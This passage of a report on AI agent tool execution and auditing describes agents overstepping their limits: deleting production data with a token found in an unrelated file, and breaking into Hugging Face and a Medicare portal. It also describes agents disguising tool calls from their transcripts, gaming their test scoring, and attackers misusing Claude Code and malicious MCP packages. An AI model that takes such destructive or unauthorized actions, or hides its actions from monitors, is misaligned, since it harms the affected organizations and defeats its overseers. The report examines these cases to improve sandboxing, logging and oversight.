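2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains.
4. It used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` command.
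5. The volume held production data. Railway's API deleted it, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

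PocketOS could in principle have stopped this. The command contained the word `volumeDelete` in plain text, so even a crude check could have held it for approval. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor requested approval. PocketOS relied on written rules against destructive actions, and Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". In a sandbox with only the files the task required, the agent would not have found the token. A list of permitted hosts would probably have been less useful, since the staging system seems to have run on Railway too.

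Crane also quotes the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote this afterward, in response to a question, so it is weaker evidence of the cause than the command itself.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be and that each one is "effectively root", meaning that it permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but the limits it lists mostly restrict where a token works, and PocketOS needed a limit on which operations a token could perform. A token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's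 data.

Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. This kind of protection works even when every check before the call has failed, provided the agent can't remove it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while working on a request to renumber pages. Baude got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

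Cross also describes a Claude Code session in September 2026 that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told the agent to change only a test copy. The cause was a Windows junction, a folder that points to another folder. A path check like the one in the Norvale firm's application has to follow such pointers, or it will approve a deletion that only appears to stay inside the test copy.

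### A tool package that turned malicious

In the PocketOS case the tool did what the model asked, but a tool can also do something else. The package `postmark-mcp` was an MCP server that let an assistant send email through the delivery service Postmark. Developers installed it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and ran it themselves.

The security company Koi found that the first fifteen versions of the package worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to its developer. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the attacker copied the code from Postmark's public repository and reused the name.

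ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. Developers therefore had about two days to start trusting the package, which doesn't fit well with Koi's account of a trusted tool that went bad after becoming part of their daily work. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in an open database of software flaws, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version.

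Nobody knows how much email the attacker received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, representing about 300 organizations, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. I would treat this as an upper estimate because Paubox puts total downloads before removal at 1,643, a single organization can download a package many times, and Koi sells a product that screens packages like this one.

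Suppose the Norvale firm had installed this package for its assistant. The model calls `send_email` with a supplier's address and a short message. The application's check passes the call to an employee, who sees the right recipient and approves it. The package's code then adds the second recipient and reports that the email has been sent. The approval doesn't catch this because it covers only what the model requests, and nothing in the call or the result looks wrong.

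The firm could still have caught it, because it ran the package on its own machines and could have read the code, stayed on a version it had reviewed, or compared each new version with the last. It could not have done any of this with a remote MCP server, whose code stays with the operator. Koi also recommends searching email logs for the extra recipient. A list of permitted hosts would probably not have helped, because the copy went out as part of an ordinary Postmark email.

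Koi says customers missed it because developers install MCP servers on their own initiative, so the servers don't appear in the company's software inventory and nobody assesses the supplier. The package's developer deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept sending email to the attacker, so each customer had to do its own cleanup.

Similar packages have appeared since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the name of an official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package ran its code during installation and sent out details such as the computer's name. A check on tool calls would not have stopped this, because the code ran without a tool call.

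### Repositories and plugins that run commands

The usual defence against a bad update is pinning, which means fixing a package at one reviewed version. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell that broke pinning for plugins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Trent explains that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that the code they ended up with matched it. An attacker could therefore run code on a developer's machine without any click from the developer, even if the customer had reviewed and pinned the plugin.

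Other flaws allow the files an agent works on to start commands. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight such flaws across seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched at publication. They involve Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. A project folder can contain a Git settings file, and some settings name another program for Git to start. If a developer receives a folder with malicious settings and opens it in a coding agent, the agent's routine use of Git can start the attacker's program.

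An approval prompt is little help here. At most, the developer would see a harmless Git command, which many people let their agent run without asking. The agent's log of tool calls would show the same command. An operating system log could show the program that Git started, if the customer had turned on that kind of logging and someone read it.

Cursor had a related flaw in the step that asks whether the user trusts a repository. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 11 August that a repository could run commands before the user answered. A careful answer could not have prevented this. Cursor fixed the flaw within three days and then closed the report as "informative", a label bug-reporting programs generally use for reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities.

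A sandbox would have limited the damage from all of these flaws. The attacker's program would have started inside it, with access only to the project and whatever else the developer had put there, which may still include secrets.

### How many developers sandbox or log their agents?

The best recent figures come from a survey of coding-agent users that Wu and colleagues conducted in August and September 2026. Of these developers, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted what the agent could access, and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, which surprised the researchers. Requiring approval or warnings was therefore about three times as common as keeping a record, even though people often approve actions without looking closely.

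Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate. The researchers tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any. Developers who were more concerned about the risks didn't use more safeguards either. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers.

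"Restricting access" can mean much less than a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked 68 people who used coding agents specifically about sandboxes. Of these, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in one, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never tried. Among those 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former sandbox users complained most about network connections and having to set up their tools and logins again. Prasakis describes the survey as informal, with some respondents recruited through personal contacts. A third of the sample worked in security, so sandboxes may well be rarer among developers in general.

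Both surveys counted individuals, so neither measures what share of organizations log or sandbox tool calls. Many organizations may not know whether their own tool calls are logged or sandboxed. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 32 managers and specialists at 27 organizations in the public and private sectors consistently described unapproved use of AI tools as widespread. They mostly described informal use of public AI tools, not agents with shell access, but a security team can't log the tool calls of software it doesn't know about.

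The surveys focus on coding, but that is also the largest known use of such tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that software development accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads. The surveys still reveal little about agents that handle customer service or payments.

### AWS's case for central execution

If most developers don't build these protections, it may be better to run tools somewhere that already has them. AWS makes this argument for server-side tools on Bedrock, saying they improve an application's "security, reliability, and governance posture". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side custom tools using the Responses API* (29 January 2026) adds that the tools run within the security and compliance boundaries of the customer's own AWS accounts.

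AWS says that a Lambda function needs no separate token and can reach a particular resource on a private network without access to the whole network. It also says that a company can manage its tools, permissions and logs in one place with AgentCore Gateway.

The argument is persuasive when the tools would otherwise run on a laptop full of old tokens and unreviewed packages. It is weaker for many other client-side tools, because the "client" in an API is whatever program calls the model, and that program often runs on a well-protected server. If the Norvale firm runs its assistant on such a server, with one set of tools and one log for all employees, it already has most of what AWS describes.

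The documented cases also show how much depends on the design of the central system:

| Case | What central execution could improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | One fix protects every user | The agent and database were already on one managed platform, and the agent deleted the data anyway |
| PocketOS | No token on the laptop, and no deletion tool on the agent's list | A central shell tool with a broad token could send the same command |
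| `postmark-mcp` | One reviewed copy, which one team can remove | A malicious version would copy the email of every user at once |
| Flaws in coding agents | The attacker's program starts on a temporary machine | It can read any code and secrets on that machine |

The PocketOS incident best supports AWS's position. A central service that offered the agent a few narrow tools would have had no reason to include one for deleting volumes. But central management would not have been enough without that narrow set of tools. Railway's API was itself a central, managed system, and it carried out the deletion because the token was valid. Bedrock could also carry out such a deletion if a customer connected a deletion tool through AgentCore Gateway, since that mode has no approval step.

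For `postmark-mcp`, a central copy would mainly have made cleanup easier. An AWS Lambda function would have run the malicious line just as a laptop did, but a company could have replaced one central copy in minutes, without first having to find copies on fifty laptops.

Central execution also makes logging easier, because one party can turn it on for everyone. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28,487,431 tool calls by agents that ran in the cloud on GitHub, an average of 45.6 per logged session. More than a third were shell commands. Individual developers didn't have to build a logging system to produce these records. Only a fifth of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey log their agents' actions.

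### Who owns the central system?

A company can get all of these benefits without the model's provider owning the central system. It can run its own gateway for MCP servers, approve packages for everyone and start each agent on a temporary machine in its own data centre. Its security team can then read the raw logs, refuse a call and remove a bad package without asking another company. In API terms, the tools would still be client-side.

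Bedrock's Lambda mode falls between server-side and client-side execution, because the customer's own function runs on AWS's machines. In the ShadowLeak case, OpenAI owned the whole system, so it could fix the flaw for everyone, but its customers had no record of the leak.

One weakness of a customer-owned system is that someone has to maintain it. A large bank can employ people to review packages and watch the logs. PocketOS describes itself as a small business, and it had left a token with access to its live data in an unrelated file. Such a firm may well be safer with a rented system, as long as it checks what the agent can delete there and keeps a backup the agent can't reach.

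## What can the provider, the receiving service or an outside investigator see?

With a client-side tool, the provider sees the call and whatever result the application returns, but not the execution. For example, it would have had no sign that the malicious `postmark-mcp` package was sending copies of emails to a stranger.

A provider can, however, compare traffic across all its customers and notice patterns that no single customer has the data to see. Anthropic did this with 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It summarized each account's activity and concluded that skill at orchestrating agents now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does.

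### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and MCP servers. Claude requested the steps, and ordinary security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, carried them out on systems outside Anthropic's control.

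Anthropic could still learn a good deal from the requests and returned results. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. This kept them hidden for a while, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak the framework made several requests per second, far too many for a person typing. Claude took in much more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

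The usage logs also showed when the operators worked. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

Checking each tool call separately would probably have missed the campaign, because the evidence was in the sequence and volume of calls. The provider can see both wherever the tools run. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

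However, Anthropic writes that it can see only the use of Claude, so it would have missed any work the attackers did with another company's model. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, but doesn't describe what those teams did. Claude's output was also unreliable, since it sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

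Outside experts complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on a cyberattack usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other organizations can look for in their own logs. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know where the model had hallucinated and how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with companies and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it. Other organizations had no indicators to check the account against.

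Anthropic has since started to publish indicators. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, lists domains, a network address and app names for one operation, a network of fake dating apps. But indicators may be losing some of their value. A Russian espionage group in the same report used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognized it, so a published description of that malware could be out of date within days.

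The September report also shows how any one provider can fail to recognize an operation. The dating-app network used other companies' models for everything except the conversations, so each provider's records held only part of the operation. In another case, criminals stole a victim's AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so the traffic would have appeared under a legitimate customer's account.

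### Signed requests from agents

The service that receives a tool call logs it, but the log may not show that an agent made the request. A call made with a user's token usually appears under that user's name, and a visit to a public web page may not be linked to any account.

Websites have long relied on the user-agent string, a line of text that names the program making a request. Any program can copy another's string. A site can also check the request's network address against a list published by the program's operator, but this works only if the operator keeps the list current.

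Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, base it on an existing method for signing web requests. The operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The process has three steps:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a standard address on its website.
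2. The agent's software signs parts of each request and adds the signature, along with a list of the signed parts.
3. The receiving site rebuilds the signed text from the request it got, fetches the public key and checks that the two match.

The list of signed parts could look like this, with line breaks added:

```text
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority");
    created=1788000000;expires=1788000300;
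    keyid="(fingerprint of the key)";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
```

Here `@authority` is the host that the request goes to. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, a signature must cover either this host or the full web address, while the request's method, path and body are optional. These options matter if a site later uses the signature as evidence. The signature in the example proves that someone with the operator's key signed a request to the site at a certain time, but not whether the request read a page or deleted a record.

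OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, says that Shopify announced support in May 2026 and that Google began signing its crawlers' requests in June. An IETF working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft in September, but it isn't yet a standard, and Lumar says its use on the open web is still niche.

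Where a tool runs determines who can sign its requests. OpenAI can sign the requests that ChatGPT's agent sends from OpenAI's machines, but the Norvale firm would need its own key and directory to sign requests from its client-side tools.

Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) adds that a verified agent can still do something the site doesn't want. A signature identifies the operator but doesn't show the agent's purpose. An attacker can also send unsigned requests, and the missing signature will not look suspicious as long as signing is rare.

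### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran both the model and the agents, so it had by far the fullest record, but was slow to check it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until well after it had ended and the FBI knew about it.

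Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). Hugging Face could use these records to see what the agents did on its systems, but the transcripts containing the agents' reasons were at OpenAI.

OpenAI let outsiders examine some of these transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, sent two staff members. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined them. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what they had to work with:

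- more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorized message board that the agents had set up
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000

OpenAI initially supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a broader one. METR tested the new set by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had pieces missing, METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. METR could run this test because it had both the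 board's messages and the transcripts. An investigator with only the transcripts would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

With this material, METR could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It could also reconstruct the order of events and identify the agents' stated reasons. Their main motive seems to have been finding out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

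METR was less certain that the records were accurate. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment, but it concedes that a more ambitious deception might leave no sign in a transcript. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, which OpenAI copied the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

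Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so METR had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Sol had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behavior was plainly malicious. METR checked what it could by hand but had to rely considerably on these summaries.

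OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI's own 37-page report gives a wider account, which Fortune (2026) says covers the period from before the attack to the days after it. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims.

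OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it gives little help in judging whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

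Shortly after the break-in became public, The Decoder reported on a proposal by METR calling on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Under the proposal, independent researchers would ideally conduct the investigations or at least review the results.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to trace who knew about the breach.

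| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
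| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been informed | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." So for up to 54 days OpenAI had the record but may not have known what was in it. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay but not the second, which depended on when OpenAI decided to disclose.

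The Australian side also added delays. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and senior officials heard about it more than a week later. But most of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information, and offered to provide supporting evidence. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account with the portal's own logs, if it still had those from June. The agent had, however, obtained non-public files (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026). By then the government suspected that three more of its systems might be affected (Hollingworth, 2026).

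Disclosure came even later in the case of a German wiki site that OpenAI's agents had taken over earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

### Receipts and logs that outsiders can check

METR and Services Australia both depended on records that OpenAI had made, selected and handed over. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such records easier to verify.

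*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs a tool signs a receipt for each call, containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The software gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier but not the signing key, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a mailbox search that never happened. This helps an operator detect false reports of tool use in its own model's output. It is less suitable for outside investigators, because checking a receipt requires the same secret key that signs it, so anyone who can verify receipts could also forge them.

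*Epistemic Guard* (2026) avoids this by using a private key for signing and a public key for checking, as Web Bot Auth does. Its receipts also record whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, which would have shown which of the Norvale firm's five calls had failed. The software puts the receipts into a Merkle tree. It hashes each receipt, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any receipt changes that final hash, so later changes are easy to detect.

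To show that a receipt is in the log, the operator only has to supply one hash for each level of the tree. A log of a million receipts has about 20 levels, so the proof is short, and it reveals none of the other receipts. But an outsider has to have saved the final hash at the time. Otherwise the operator could change a receipt and rebuild the whole tree without being detected.

A receipt can have a valid signature and still be false. If an agent disguises a command inside its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents learned to do, software outside the sandbox could sign the misleading version. A call also won't appear in the log if the software never made a receipt for it. Still, with signed times, METR would not have had to estimate when each action took place.

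Receipts from the receiving service would give an investigator evidence that doesn't come from the operator. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes confidential receipts that the service attests. They would be useful for ordinary calls, such as a payment or a file download, but probably less useful for a break-in, because a service that hasn't detected an intruder can't be expected to issue receipts that describe the intruder's actions correctly.

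Some providers already sign part of what their models produce. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its API can confirm that Claude wrote a block when an application sends it back. *Beyond Training* estimates that a regulator could get other companies to adopt similar signatures within 6 to 12 months. These signatures let the provider recognize its own output, but proof that a third party could check would need further specification.

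### Privacy and confidentiality

A provider that looks for misuse across customers may read material from people who never chose to deal with it. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude, including live credentials for a Russian government database and internal code from major Chinese companies. Anthropic presents this as misconduct by the two companies, and they did expose their users. But Anthropic also read enough of the traffic to describe individual users' work in a public report. Customers with ordinary business secrets may reasonably ask how much of their traffic an investigator would see.

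Zero data retention addresses part of that concern, but it removes the history a provider needs to connect events over weeks. Metadata can partly replace that history. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to link accounts that belong to the same proxy network. Metadata reveals less than the text of a conversation, though it still shows when and how intensively a customer works.

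Companies also have secrets to protect in an investigation. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. Those transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests. Transcripts from a customer's agent could contain the customer's emails, contracts or patient files, and the customer would also have a say in what is disclosed.

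Receipts reveal less because they can contain hashes in place of the data, but people can sometimes work out the data from a plain hash. If a receipt from the Norvale firm includes the hash of a call to open `planning/suppliers.docx`, anyone who guesses the path and knows the format can compute the same hash and confirm the guess. The firm can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the data before hashing, but it would then have to give that value to any investigator who needs to check the receipt.
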